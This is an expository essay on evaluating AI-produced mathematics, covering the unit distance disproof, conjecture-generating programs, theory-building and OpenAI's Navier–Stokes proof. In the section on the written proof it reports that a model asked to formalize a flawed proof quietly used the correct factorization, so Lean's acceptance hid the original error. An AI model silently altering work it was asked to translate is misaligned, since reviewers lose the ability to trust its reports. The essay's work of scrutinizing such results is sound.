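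Some evidence suggests that public accounts of AI results explain less than ordinary papers do. Ding (2026), in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, compared the two on 11 problems, using software that scores texts by their wording. Human papers scored 1.18 standard deviations higher on explaining methods and 0.72 higher on stating assumptions and limits. AI accounts scored 1.01 higher on claiming to have resolved the problem. The sample is small and comes from only a few groups, so the differences may reflect how those groups write more than what their systems can do. But when a text explains little about its methods and limits, it is harder to judge whether the result is new and how much people helped.

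### Questions to ask a claimant

1. Who searched for earlier solutions, and how? A good search looks for the statement in the language of neighbouring fields, for stronger theorems that imply it, and in contest archives. At least one specialist should have taken part.
2. When did the model's training data end, and what could it look up? Ask for the search log if it had internet access.
3. What is new: the theorem, the method or both? Ask for the closest earlier result and what the proof adds to it.
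4. Who chose the problem, and from what list? Ask what happened to the other problems on it.
5. What were the exact prompts? Look for suggested lemmas, named techniques and anything that reveals whether the statement is true.
6. How many runs were there, and who picked the successful one? If an expert read 50 attempts to find it, the expert did part of the work.
7. Did anyone carry ideas from one run to another? This includes ideas from a different model.
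8. What changed between the raw output and the published proof? Ask for both versions, and check the hardest step first.
9. Does the same prompt work again? Ask for the number of successes in, say, ten fresh runs, and for outside access to the model if possible.
10. Which person understands the proof and will answer questions about it? If nobody does, the result may still be correct, but the claimant can't yet say with much confidence what is new in it.

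## Judging importance: solving problems, posing them and building theories

A theorem can be correct, new and produced entirely by a machine, yet matter to almost nobody. Mathematicians have no formula for importance. Epoch AI's tiers for open problems and Feng and colleagues' levels of significance both depend on specialists' judgment, but specialists tend to ask the same few questions about a result.

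### How mathematicians rate a result

To judge a result's importance, mathematicians ask how long and how hard other people tried, what else follows from the answer, whether the method works on other problems, and whether the proof explains why the statement is true. A result can do well on one count and badly on another. The Jacobian conjecture was open for 87 years, and in 1998 Stephen Smale put it on his list of 18 problems for the next century. But The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg as saying that the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing", except that there are a lot of polynomials and that machines can check them more easily than people can. This is a little harsh, since nobody will now waste years trying to prove the conjecture in three or more dimensions, but a bare formula doesn't show why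 the conjecture fails there.

Effort is the easiest of these things to overestimate. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), in which nine mathematicians explain the AI proof and comment on it, reports that Erdős offered $300 in 1982 for settling the conjecture and had raised the prize to $500 by 1995. Noga Alon writes there that he believes every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Bloom adds that most of the effort probably went into trying to prove the conjecture, because Erdős always said he believed it. Since the conjecture was false, the attempt to disprove it may have had little more attention than many obscure problems get.

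### The unit distance conjecture

#### The question and the old answer

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart in a row give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

Shrinking the grid gives more. In the grid of whole-number points, consider pairs at distance √65. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², every point away from the edge has 16 neighbours at this distance. If we shrink the grid by a factor of √65, these distances all become 1, and there are about 8n pairs. With 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 in place of 65 = 5 × 13, each point has 32 such neighbours. Every further prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number again, but it also lengthens the distance, so the grid needs more points. The best compromise gives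 about

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs for some constant C. The exponent is above 1, but it sinks towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that for any fixed δ above 0, the count is below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3).

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are infinitely many n for which some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs. According to OpenAI (2026), the company was testing this general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems. The proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton soon showed that 0.014 works.

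Nobody could draw such an arrangement. When n is 10⁷¹, n^1.014 is only about 10 times n, while a shrunken grid of that size has billions of pairs per point. By a rough estimate, the new guarantee exceeds the grid's count only when n has around 10²¹ digits. The result concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so only a proof could establish it.

#### The idea of the construction

Another construction projects a high-dimensional grid onto the plane. It starts with f arrows of length 1 in different directions and marks every point that can be reached by adding some of them. With a suitable choice of directions, this gives n = 2^f different points. Each point has f neighbours at distance 1, one for each arrow that can be added or dropped. That makes f × 2^(f−1) pairs, or ½ n log₂ n. This is more than the row or the simple grid gives, but log n grows more slowly than any positive power of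 n.

To do better, the number of neighbours must also grow exponentially with f. Suppose there are n = A^f points and each has about B^f neighbours, where A and B stay fixed and B is above 1. Then the number of pairs is about

½ × A^f × B^f = ½ n^(1 + log B/log A).

The extra term log B/log A doesn't shrink as f grows, so any δ slightly below it disproves the conjecture. The hard part is finding exponentially many arrows of length 1 whose sums repeatedly fall on the same fairly small set of points.

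The arrows of length 1 come from number theory. The points of the ordinary grid are the Gaussian integers, numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Here the prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length exactly 1. The model used grids of numbers from larger number systems, called number fields. Each number has f complex values that act like coordinates, so the grid has many dimensions, and taking one coordinate of each number gives a point in the plane. A suitable prime splits into f pairs of factors like the pair above. Each pair offers two choices of which factor to divide by the other, so the number of arrows can grow exponentially with f.

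Two losses can wipe out this gain if they grow too fast with f. Some combinations of factors don't correspond to actual numbers in the system, and the grid may become too sparse. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich's 1964 work provides infinite towers of number fields, each containing the one before, in which the losses don't grow too fast. Alon and colleagues' simplified version then uses a high enough power of a single prime to make the gain exceed the losses. The high power also makes A enormous, which is why this version gives a δ of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸.

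#### What specialists called new and familiar

Most of the ideas were familiar. Number theorists had used towers of this kind to build error-correcting codes and sphere packings, and Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument to produce numbers from small primes. Melanie Matchett Wood complained that the AI paper didn't properly cite this closely related work.

The new step was to use number systems of ever higher degree. Arul Shankar, a number theorist, explains that Erdős had kept the number system fixed and used more and more primes, while the model kept the primes fixed and changed the system. Number theorists often make that switch, but they much less often use systems of increasing degree for a problem that stays in the plane. Shankar called the proof very "human" but extremely ingenious.

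Sawin gives a good reason why people missed it. The natural first attempt is to replace the Gaussian integers with another fixed number system, but any such system gives exactly Erdős's old bound. Nothing in the calculation suggests trying a sequence of systems. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using systems of limited degree. He had thought of letting the degree increase, but found this frightening because it takes so much time and often fails.

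Wood believes that experts like the nine in the paper would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier and asked for one. But nobody had a reason to do that. Wood's guess is plausible but can't be tested, and even if it is right, the model still deserves credit for deciding where to look. Shankar noticed that the model spent most of its recorded reasoning trying to disprove the conjecture.

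Timothy Gowers proposes a way to make such judgements less vague. He measures a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. If the hints amount to k yes-or-no answers and the experts need time t to finish from there, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t, since someone without the hints could try all 2ᵏ combinations. For the unit distance proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to let the number systems grow while the primes stay small. Gowers suspects that the full list is fairly short. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about how few different distances n points can have, a related problem, would need many more hints. The measure distinguishes proofs that are hard to find from proofs that are long, but nobody has computed it for either of these proofs, and it should give surprising hints more weight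 than obvious ones.

#### What followed from it

People began to build on the result at once. The day after the announcement, a discussion of the best possible exponent started on MathOverflow, a question site for researchers. Sawin wrote up his improvement as *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). By June, *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) had drawn on that discussion and two public collections of data for improving the exponent.

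Within a week, human researchers had adapted the method to disprove a second major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. In *A new 'golden age' of mathematics may be dawning*, kolaking identifies it as the sum-product conjecture. Under this conjecture, a set of n numbers must have close to n² different sums or close to n² different products. For example, the numbers 1 to 10 have only 19 different sums of two members but 42 different products, while 1, 2, 4, …, 512 have 19 products but 55 sums.

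Bloom asks whether the proof improves our understanding of discrete geometry and answers with a "moderated yes". The proof shows that deep number theory bears on such questions much more than people suspected. But it adds no new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. Sawin found serious obstacles to extending the method to Guth and Katz's problem or to unit distances in three dimensions. So the result rates very highly for solving a problem on which so much earlier effort had failed, well for reuse, and less well for explanation.

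### What has to happen before a proof

Erdős had already done part of the work by writing down a good question before the model started. A test that supplies the statements to prove doesn't measure the several other steps involved in finding a theorem worth proving.

Before anyone can solve a problem, someone has to pose it, and the question can be excellent even if that person guesses the answer wrong. In 1782 Leonhard Euler asked about Latin squares, grids in which each symbol appears once in every row and column. Two squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces every pair of symbols exactly once. Euler guessed that no orthogonal pairs exist for sizes 6, 10, 14 and so on. The Indian Express' *When machines do math* recounts that R. C. Bose, S. S. Shrikhande and E. T. Parker refuted him nearly 180 years later. His guess was right for size 6 but wrong for all the larger sizes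 in his list. Nobody yet knows whether three mutually orthogonal squares of size 10 exist, which is one of the problems in HorizonMath.

Mathematicians also need intermediate statements to work towards. Fermat's Last Theorem dates from 1637, but for most of its history they had no definite intermediate goal. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey noticed that a counterexample would produce a very strange curve. Ken Ribet then proved that such a curve would contradict an existing conjecture about elliptic curves, so proving the conjecture would also prove the theorem. In 1994 Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, finished proving as much of the conjecture as the theorem required.

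Definitions can matter as much as theorems. In 1888 Richard Dedekind defined the whole numbers as any system that has a first element and a successor for each element and that satisfies certain axioms. He showed that any two such systems have the same structure, so it doesn't matter what numbers "really" are. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Avigad (2026) describes this approach as part of a new style of mathematics that mathematicians took decades to accept.

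A theory is a body of definitions and theorems that makes many problems easier at once. In 1949, André Weil made several conjectures about counting solutions of equations. Alexander Grothendieck and others rebuilt algebraic geometry on new definitions, partly to prove these conjectures, and Pierre Deligne completed the proof in the 1970s. Not everyone saw the value of this kind of work at the time. Avigad quotes a 1964 letter in which the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel compared the writer of a book in the modern style to "a pig broken into a beautiful garden". Early reactions to an AI-built theory could be just as unreliable, whether favorable or unfavorable.

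### Machines that propose conjectures

Computers have been proposing mathematical statements for fifty years. Douglas Lenat's program AM, the subject of his 1976 thesis, began with about a hundred simple concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for making new ones and scoring how interesting they were. One rule was to look for extreme cases. When AM applied it to the divisors of a number, it found the primes, which have very few divisors. AM also came up with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. But Lenat had written the rules and interpreted the output. He and John Seely Brown later concluded that AM worked partly because its programming language was so close to elementary mathematics that small changes to its code often produced meaningful concepts. The same methods did not produce meaningful concepts in more advanced mathematics.

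Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, from the 1980s, proposed inequalities between properties of graphs. It kept an inequality if no stored graph violated it and if, for at least one stored graph, it gave a tighter bound than every inequality already on its list. One of its conjectures was that the average distance between two points of a connected graph never exceeds the size of the largest set of points with no links between them. Fan Chung proved this in 1988. The program produced the conjecture and a person proved it, which is the opposite of what usually happens now.

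The Ramanujan Machine, which researchers at the Technion in Israel presented in 2021, searches for formulas for famous constants by matching digits. One of its finds was

e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − …))).

These three programs measured interest by a hand-made score, sharpness on known examples and numerical agreement with a simple formula, respectively. Each measure filters out some worthless results, but none is the same as importance. For example, anyone with one formula for e can use elementary algebra to get infinitely many more that match to as many digits. A program that earned a point for each could keep raising its score without finding anything deeper. Tao sees this as a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. He expects AI to make the problem worse because it is so good at finding gaps between a measure and what it stands for.

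Recent systems have helped with more substantial statements. In an April 2026 paper on Ramsey theory, which studies patterns that must appear in large structures, AI guessed a general rule from the results of a computer search. kolaking reports that it then proved the rule and helped with the formalization. People had set up the search and knew what sort of rule they wanted.

Language models can also directly rate how interesting a conjecture is. Gemini selected the OEIS conjectures partly for interest, but nearly half come from entries without outside references, which suggests that few mathematicians found those entries interesting.

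#### Asking for a definition

The qtBench problems come closest to testing whether a system can make a good definition. One solved case extends the staircase paths from the earlier section on choosing problems. Each of the five paths already has an area, and the new task is to give each path a second natural number so that the pairs match the polynomial

q³ + q²t + qt + qt² + t³.

The exponents of q are the areas. For example, the path of area 3 must receive the value 0, and the path of area 0 must receive the value 3. The rule must also work for grids of every size. James Haglund found such a rule by following a path that bounces between the staircase and the diagonal. According to Cainelli and colleagues, finding it took the community eight years, even though a computer can check the rule on small cases in moments.

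Cainelli and colleagues asked experts what makes such a rule meaningful, but the experts gave no formal criterion. A Lean proof that the numbers always match wouldn't show that a rule is meaningful, because an arbitrary assignment can match too. So even in this narrow area, where computers can check the numbers perfectly, nobody has a mechanical test for a good definition.

### The dispute over theory-building

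In July 2026 Epoch AI wrote that all of AI's best mathematical results so far had come from applying known techniques. The unit distance proof fits this description, since its ingenuity lay in combining existing tools. Epoch AI said that developing new theory from scratch to solve a problem would be a significant step forward.

In his comments on that proof, Daniel Litt gives a reason to think the difference matters. He says that many mathematicians in his field, algebraic geometry, work on programs rather than problems. Much of their work is finding out which statements are worth proving, and he thinks it unusual for a well-known open problem to be solved by a clever argument without new theory. He expected AI's impact on such areas, minimal until then, to grow soon.

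Tsimerman and Gowers expect machines to do this work too. Tsimerman argues mainly that sceptics' predictions have repeatedly failed. Gowers can see people keeping an advantage on hard problems only if AI searches through possible hints much less efficiently than they do, and he saw no obvious sign of this in the model's reasoning. He also guesses that AI will soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions, but he gives no argument for this.

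The two sides may disagree more about the amount of ability than about the kind. Litt told Epoch AI in January that there is a continuum between applying a known technique and inventing one, and that a new technique is arguably a hundred old things put together. If so, a system that combines two distant fields today could produce something people would call a theory once it can keep track of a hundred ideas for months. But nobody knows whether time is the only thing missing, and Litt wasn't sure that it is.

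#### What the autumn results change

When Gowers first heard about the unit distance result, he mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete, and was relieved to learn that it was a disproof. He reasoned that a machine might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but that a proof would probably have needed a major new idea.

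There was less reason for that relief after 26 October, when OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs in order to point in every direction. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* explains that people had settled the conjecture only in up to three dimensions, while OpenAI's proof covers every dimension. The manuscript proves a stronger statement about waves, Sogge's local smoothing conjecture, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

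On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13 × 13 table, each formula has more than six billion terms. Shortcuts make the determinant easy to compute, and Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. A proof has to rule out every possible shortcut, including ones nobody has thought of, so it can't be the result of a lucky guess. The next day OpenAI published nine more papers. One claims that the work needed to multiply two n × n tables grows like n^2.25, and that no method can improve on this exponent. Many researchers had expected the best exponent to be 2.

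Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that many of these results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers in three or more dimensions. It concludes that AI is apparently creating new general tools as well as solving separate problems. If specialists agree, Epoch AI's July description is out of date.

It is too early to say that they do. Mathematicians have studied fast multiplication through tensors since Volker Strassen's work around 1970, so the framework may extend an existing theory. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that, by Anthropic's account, no human mathematician had checked its proof, though Lean and a second checker had accepted it. Researchers interviewed for РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* were impressed but wanted time to study the methods.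 Tom Gur of Cambridge called the progress unprecedented. Varun Kanade of Oxford thought the results might bring a solution to the P versus NP problem closer, but that solving it would probably still need new approaches.

Gowers predicted in May that AI would soon solve many problems that people couldn't dismiss as easier than expected. If these proofs hold up, he was right. His guess about asking questions and making definitions has less support, because the headline results all answer questions that people had already posed, including one that Valiant posed 47 years earlier.

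#### What would count as new theory

The word "framework" in a news report isn't enough. Four observations together would make a strong case:

1. The system introduces a definition that specialists can't find in the literature, and the prompt didn't suggest it.
2. The proof needs it. When specialists try to do without the definition, the argument fails or becomes much longer.
3. Other people use it to answer questions that the system wasn't working on.
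4. It leads to new questions that mathematicians choose to spend time on.

A few specialists could check within months whether the tensor papers meet the first two conditions. The other conditions take longer to check, and any count of follow-up papers should exclude those from the company that built the system, since a company can easily produce hundreds of them. The unit distance proof meets the third condition but not the first, so it counts as a powerful new use of old theory.

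### Understanding as a criterion

William Thurston, a leading twentieth-century geometer, learned early in his career that proving theorems can damage a field. He quickly proved a series of dramatic results about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book, but he was much less successful at explaining the ideas behind them. Other mathematicians left the subject, and research on it collapsed. Understanding AI retells the story from Thurston's 1994 essay, in which he concluded that "more than the knowledge, people want personal understanding."

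Tao describes what has to happen before a solution fully contributes to mathematics. Someone generates a proof, someone verifies it, and someone explains it clearly. Other mathematicians then digest it and use it in their own work. Finally the result enters textbooks in its most natural form, often with a better proof than the first. AI has accelerated the first two stages, and Tao thinks it can help least with the last, which he considers the most valuable. If only the early stages get faster, proofs pile up. In a lecture at Caltech in October he went further, saying that optimising problem-solving alone was now "actively harmful" to mathematics, according to The Indian Express.

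Clear writing is only a partial remedy, because a polished AI text can make the hard step look as easy as the routine ones. Tao points out that a human author's awkward remark or unusually careful lemma often shows readers where the difficulty lies. He learned to think like the analyst Jean Bourgain by struggling through Bourgain's difficult papers.

The unit distance proof went through the middle stages unusually fast. By the time OpenAI announced the result, outside mathematicians had simplified the argument to use a single prime and cut the proof to a few pages. Victor Wang, one of the nine, thinks a longer argument would have been harder to check because fewer people would have made time for it. OpenAI says it has a 1,147-page proof for Yang–Mills theory, a part of quantum physics. In late October, the company was keeping that proof private while five physicists decided what to do with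 it. OpenAI has also asked outside experts to explain its computer science results, and says they will get the credit for what they write. That may help with explanation, but the experts first have to understand the proofs.

#### What the texts contain

Ding's comparison of AI and human writing is relevant to whether AI results help others continue the work. For each of the 11 problems, Ding matched AI accounts with up to five human papers of similar length, from a pool of 58. Software trained on other papers that clearly had or lacked features such as stating open questions then scored each text for those features. Human papers scored 1.09 standard deviations higher on raising questions for later research, while AI accounts scored 0.86 higher on connecting different fields. Scores for generality were about the same. Removing any one problem did not reverse any of the differences.

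Ding's choice of texts probably explains part of this. The AI accounts were chosen because they report solving a problem or making a substantial advance on it. The human papers addressed the same problem, usually while it was still open, so their authors had more reason to list what remained to be done. It would be fairer to compare AI solutions with human solutions to similar problems. For most of the 11 problems, the software also worked from structured summaries of the AI results, because complete texts were available for only five. The study is therefore weak evidence about how machines reason, but it suggests that people who want to build on these results will often have to work out the next questions themselves.

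#### Is an opaque proof still a discovery?

A good reply to Thurston and Tao is that people learn something new from a correct proof, whether or not anyone can explain it. OpenAI also claims to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption that certain problems have no fast solution. Hundreds of papers rely on this hypothesis. If the disproof is correct, their authors need to know now, even if understanding the argument takes ten years. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't studied.

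Formal proofs of known results show the limits of this reply. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026) discusses a project to formalize Maryna Viazovska's theorem on packing spheres in eight dimensions, which a company's AI system finished early in 2026. He considers the formal proof alone "close to worthless", since nobody doubted the theorem. The people on the project wanted to understand the proof better and build a library for later work. For an open problem, a formal proof has value even without an explanation because it settles whether the statement is true, but it has much more value with one.

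Litt imagines a library that contains a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides who can find and explain any of them. He thinks mathematicians would be thrilled and would start asking questions at once, because having a proof is only the beginning of understanding it. This convincingly answers the fear that solved problems leave mathematicians with nothing to do, but it depends on having guides who can explain the proofs. At a Royal Society meeting in late October, mathematicians complained that AI companies had flooded the field with almost impenetrable papers, which is closer to Thurston's experience with foliations than to Litt's library.

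## A worked case: the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof needs every check described so far. It comes with a Lean proof and a 166-page paper. There is a dispute about credit, and specialists have complained that they have learned very little from the proof. It answers a question that the Clay Mathematics Institute put in writing in 2000, so anyone can compare the claim with a fixed text.

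### The question and its four versions

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. For a fluid that can't be squeezed into a smaller volume, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f and ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The term (u·∇)u describes how the flow carries itself along, which can concentrate the motion into smaller and faster whirls. The term νΔu describes how viscosity smooths the motion out. Mathematicians want to know whether this smoothing always prevents the speed from becoming infinite in a finite time, which they call a blowup or singularity.

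In two dimensions the smoothing always wins. In three, the main quantity that mathematicians can control is the total energy, which is not enough to rule out ever smaller and faster whirls, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains. Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote Clay's official statement of the problem, which accepts a proof of any one of these four statements:

| | Where the fluid is | Outside force | Statement |
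|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth forever. |
| B | A box that repeats in every direction | None | The same. |
| C | All of three-dimensional space | Any smooth force | For some smooth start and some force, no flow with bounded energy stays smooth forever. |
| D | A box that repeats in every direction | Any smooth force | For some smooth start and some force, no flow stays smooth forever. |

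In A and C, the starting velocity and the force must also fade quickly at large distances.

A and C could both be true. A fluid left alone might always stay smooth, while a carefully chosen force could make it break down, so a proof of C does not by itself settle A. An unforced blowup in all of space would refute A and also prove C, because zero is a smooth force.

A model with one variable shows what the force might do. In this model, a speed v follows v′ = v² − v + f, where v² represents self-amplification, −v represents friction and f is the force. Starting from rest with no force, v stays at 0. If the force raises v to 2 and then stops, v becomes infinite after another ln 2 ≈ 0.69 units of time. The force is needed only at the beginning, so an unforced system that starts at v = 2 also blows up.

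OpenAI's construction differs because its force keeps acting until the singularity. If the force had stopped earlier, the flow at that moment would have been a smooth starting point for an unforced blowup, and OpenAI would have refuted A.

### What the proof establishes

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims C and D. Its theorem fits the wording of C well. For every positive viscosity, it gives a fluid that starts at rest and a smooth force that acts only in a bounded region for a limited time. Clay requires less, since it lets the force extend through all of space as long as it fades quickly.

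C requires a start and force for which no flow stays smooth, so showing that one flow blows up isn't enough. The paper also includes a proof that no other flow with the same start and force stays smooth.

The flow is a vortex that spirals inward and gets longer and thinner. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, mathematicians at Fudan University, rewrote the construction for human readers in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026). In their version, the width of the vortex is proportional to a scale λ that shrinks to zero, its length to λ^(1−δ) and its speed to 1/λ^(1+δ), where δ is a positive number below 1/200. When λ shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the speed grows about a thousandfold and the volume falls about a billionfold. Energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so the energy of the vortex core falls about a thousandfold, and the speed can become infinite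 while the energy stays finite.

If you choose a velocity that becomes infinite and define f as whatever makes the equations balance, that force will usually become infinite too. The vortex by itself has this problem. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) describes how to fix it by adding small, rapid waves. The velocity in a wave averages to zero, but its square does not, just as cos x averages to 0 and cos² x to 1/2. The waves can therefore carry momentum from one place to another, and they supply the momentum that the vortex lacks. The vortex amplifies each wave, then viscosity damps it. Repeated corrections remove the errors that the waves introduce, until only a smooth force remains.

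Near the singularity, this force and all its derivatives shrink faster than any power of λ, so the fluid there is almost unforced. But the proof does not show that the flow would still blow up without the remaining force.

### How OpenAI ran the search

OpenAI says the effort began on 1 September, when its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. They set an internal model that was still in training to work on all the open Millennium problems and some others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

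The researchers gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. They also included easier problems, such as whether solutions of the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, can blow up. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to construct a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts.

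The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the Lean proof. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) and 2.7 million messages between agents. The whole effort used about 300 billion tokens. The announcement reports results on two problems, Euler and Navier–Stokes, but doesn't list everything the agents tried.

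People shaped the search, though OpenAI doesn't report that they contributed any mathematics. They chose the problems, moved the agents and replaced the model with a later version partway through. They also used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect useful ideas from each group and pass them to others as prompts. The successful group received some of these prompts. OpenAI says they drew on the agents' own results, which makes the ideas the system's, but people decided when and how to share them. The announcement describes the prompts without reproducing them, so readers can't judge whether they contained hints.

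#### Cost

OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Outsiders have tried to estimate the cost more exactly using the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, gets $15 million for all 300 billion tokens, which implies $6.5 million for the 130 billion. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) gives $6–10 million for Navier–Stokes and $15–20 million in total. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run, so the true figures could be quite different.

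The greater saving in labor may be in the Lean proof. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), the consultant John D. Cook starts from an old rule of thumb that formalizing a page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours, and supposes that a research page takes 20 times as long. At 800 hours a page, 166 pages would take 132,800 hours, or about 66 years of full-time work. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the 17 hours reported for the Lean proof are elapsed time, possibly with many agents working in parallel. Even if Cook's estimate is ten times too high, few people would have attempted the job by hand.

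### Checking the Lean proof and the paper

#### The formal proof

OpenAI published the Lean files with instructions for running them through Comparator. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the code compiled as expected and that mathematicians seemed to agree the result was correct. NPR doesn't identify who reran the code or whether they used a second kernel. The check on Alpöge's later proof of the Riemann hypothesis is better documented. Hindustan Times reports that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's library, signed a statement that both the formal statement and the proof were correct.

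The files use a pre-release of Lean 4.34.0, so rerunning them with the final version, Nanoda and Lean4Lean would be a cheap precaution.

Someone also has to compare the formal statement with Fefferman's text. The best outside evidence comes from critics of the release. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge led a study of how the Lean files differ from the paper, but Hindustan Times reports that he thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". A specialist's signed comparison of each condition in C and D with the Lean definitions would be stronger evidence than either remark.

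#### The written proof

A correct Lean proof doesn't show that the paper's proof is correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with a school-level example. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and this product equals −1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model quietly used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only Lean's verdict might have thought the original proof was sound.

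Bastounis and colleagues then found two places where OpenAI's paper and Lean files differ:

- **A bound on derivatives.** To control m derivatives of a certain solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. The difference comes from an infinite sum over pairs of whole numbers. The terms shrink with distance k from the origin like 1/k³ in the paper and like 1/k⁴ in Lean. The number of pairs near distance k grows in proportion to k, so the sums behave like those of 1/k² and 1/k³, which are both finite.
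- **A bound on pressure.** This is part of the proof that no second, smooth flow exists. The paper and the Lean files split up the same integral differently, apply different inequalities and reach different bounds.

Neither mismatch casts doubt on the theorem, because Lean accepted a complete proof that uses its own versions of both bounds. But Lean hasn't checked the paper's versions, so a reader has to check those by hand. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, people have to check the written one separately.

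In the same study, Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about these two passages, and it described each discrepancy in a little over three minutes, but confirming the discrepancies by hand was slow and delicate.

Lei and Ren provide the best human check of the written argument so far. They followed the paper's construction, proved its steps in more detail and simplified some of them. For example, they reconstruct the pressure once in each round of corrections, whereas OpenAI's paper also does so at intermediate steps. They finished the second part in November. Their main theorem covers the blowup but doesn't include the claim that no second, smooth flow exists. The pressure bound matters for that claim, but similar uniqueness theorems go back decades, so a fatal error there is unlikely. A detailed reworking by two specialists is more convincing than a quick read by many, but referees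 should still check Lei and Ren's version.

### What came from earlier work

Human mathematicians devised the strategy of using an outside force. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed it for the Euler equations, with forces less smooth than Clay requires. With Fan Zheng, they extended it to a version of Navier–Stokes with much weaker friction. Córdoba told *Scientific American* that they were "a little bit in shock" at OpenAI's result (Howlett, 2026, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*).

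Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University then constructed a blowup for the Euler equations with a force that stays smooth through the moment of blowup. They had worked on the project for almost a year, with a lot of help from Claude and Codex, and had their breakthrough on 15 August, according to Willison. They released this result the evening before OpenAI's announcement, along with results on two related equations. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that these came with Lean proofs too.

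OpenAI's proof also uses a smooth outside force, but the mechanism is different. Lei and Ren explain that Alpöge and Buckmaster, like Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, build finer and finer layers of oscillation, each amplified by the flow already constructed. In OpenAI's proof, the waves supply momentum to a collapsing vortex. Using oscillations to produce a required average effect is also an established idea in fluid mathematics, and Buckmaster helped develop it in published work with Vlad Vicol. OpenAI's proof therefore combines ingredients with clear precedents in a way that appears to be new.

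Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved. So the problem was easier in August 2026 than its 90 years open would suggest. Most of the work on it also came before anyone had shown how useful a smooth force could be.

### The dispute about private drafts

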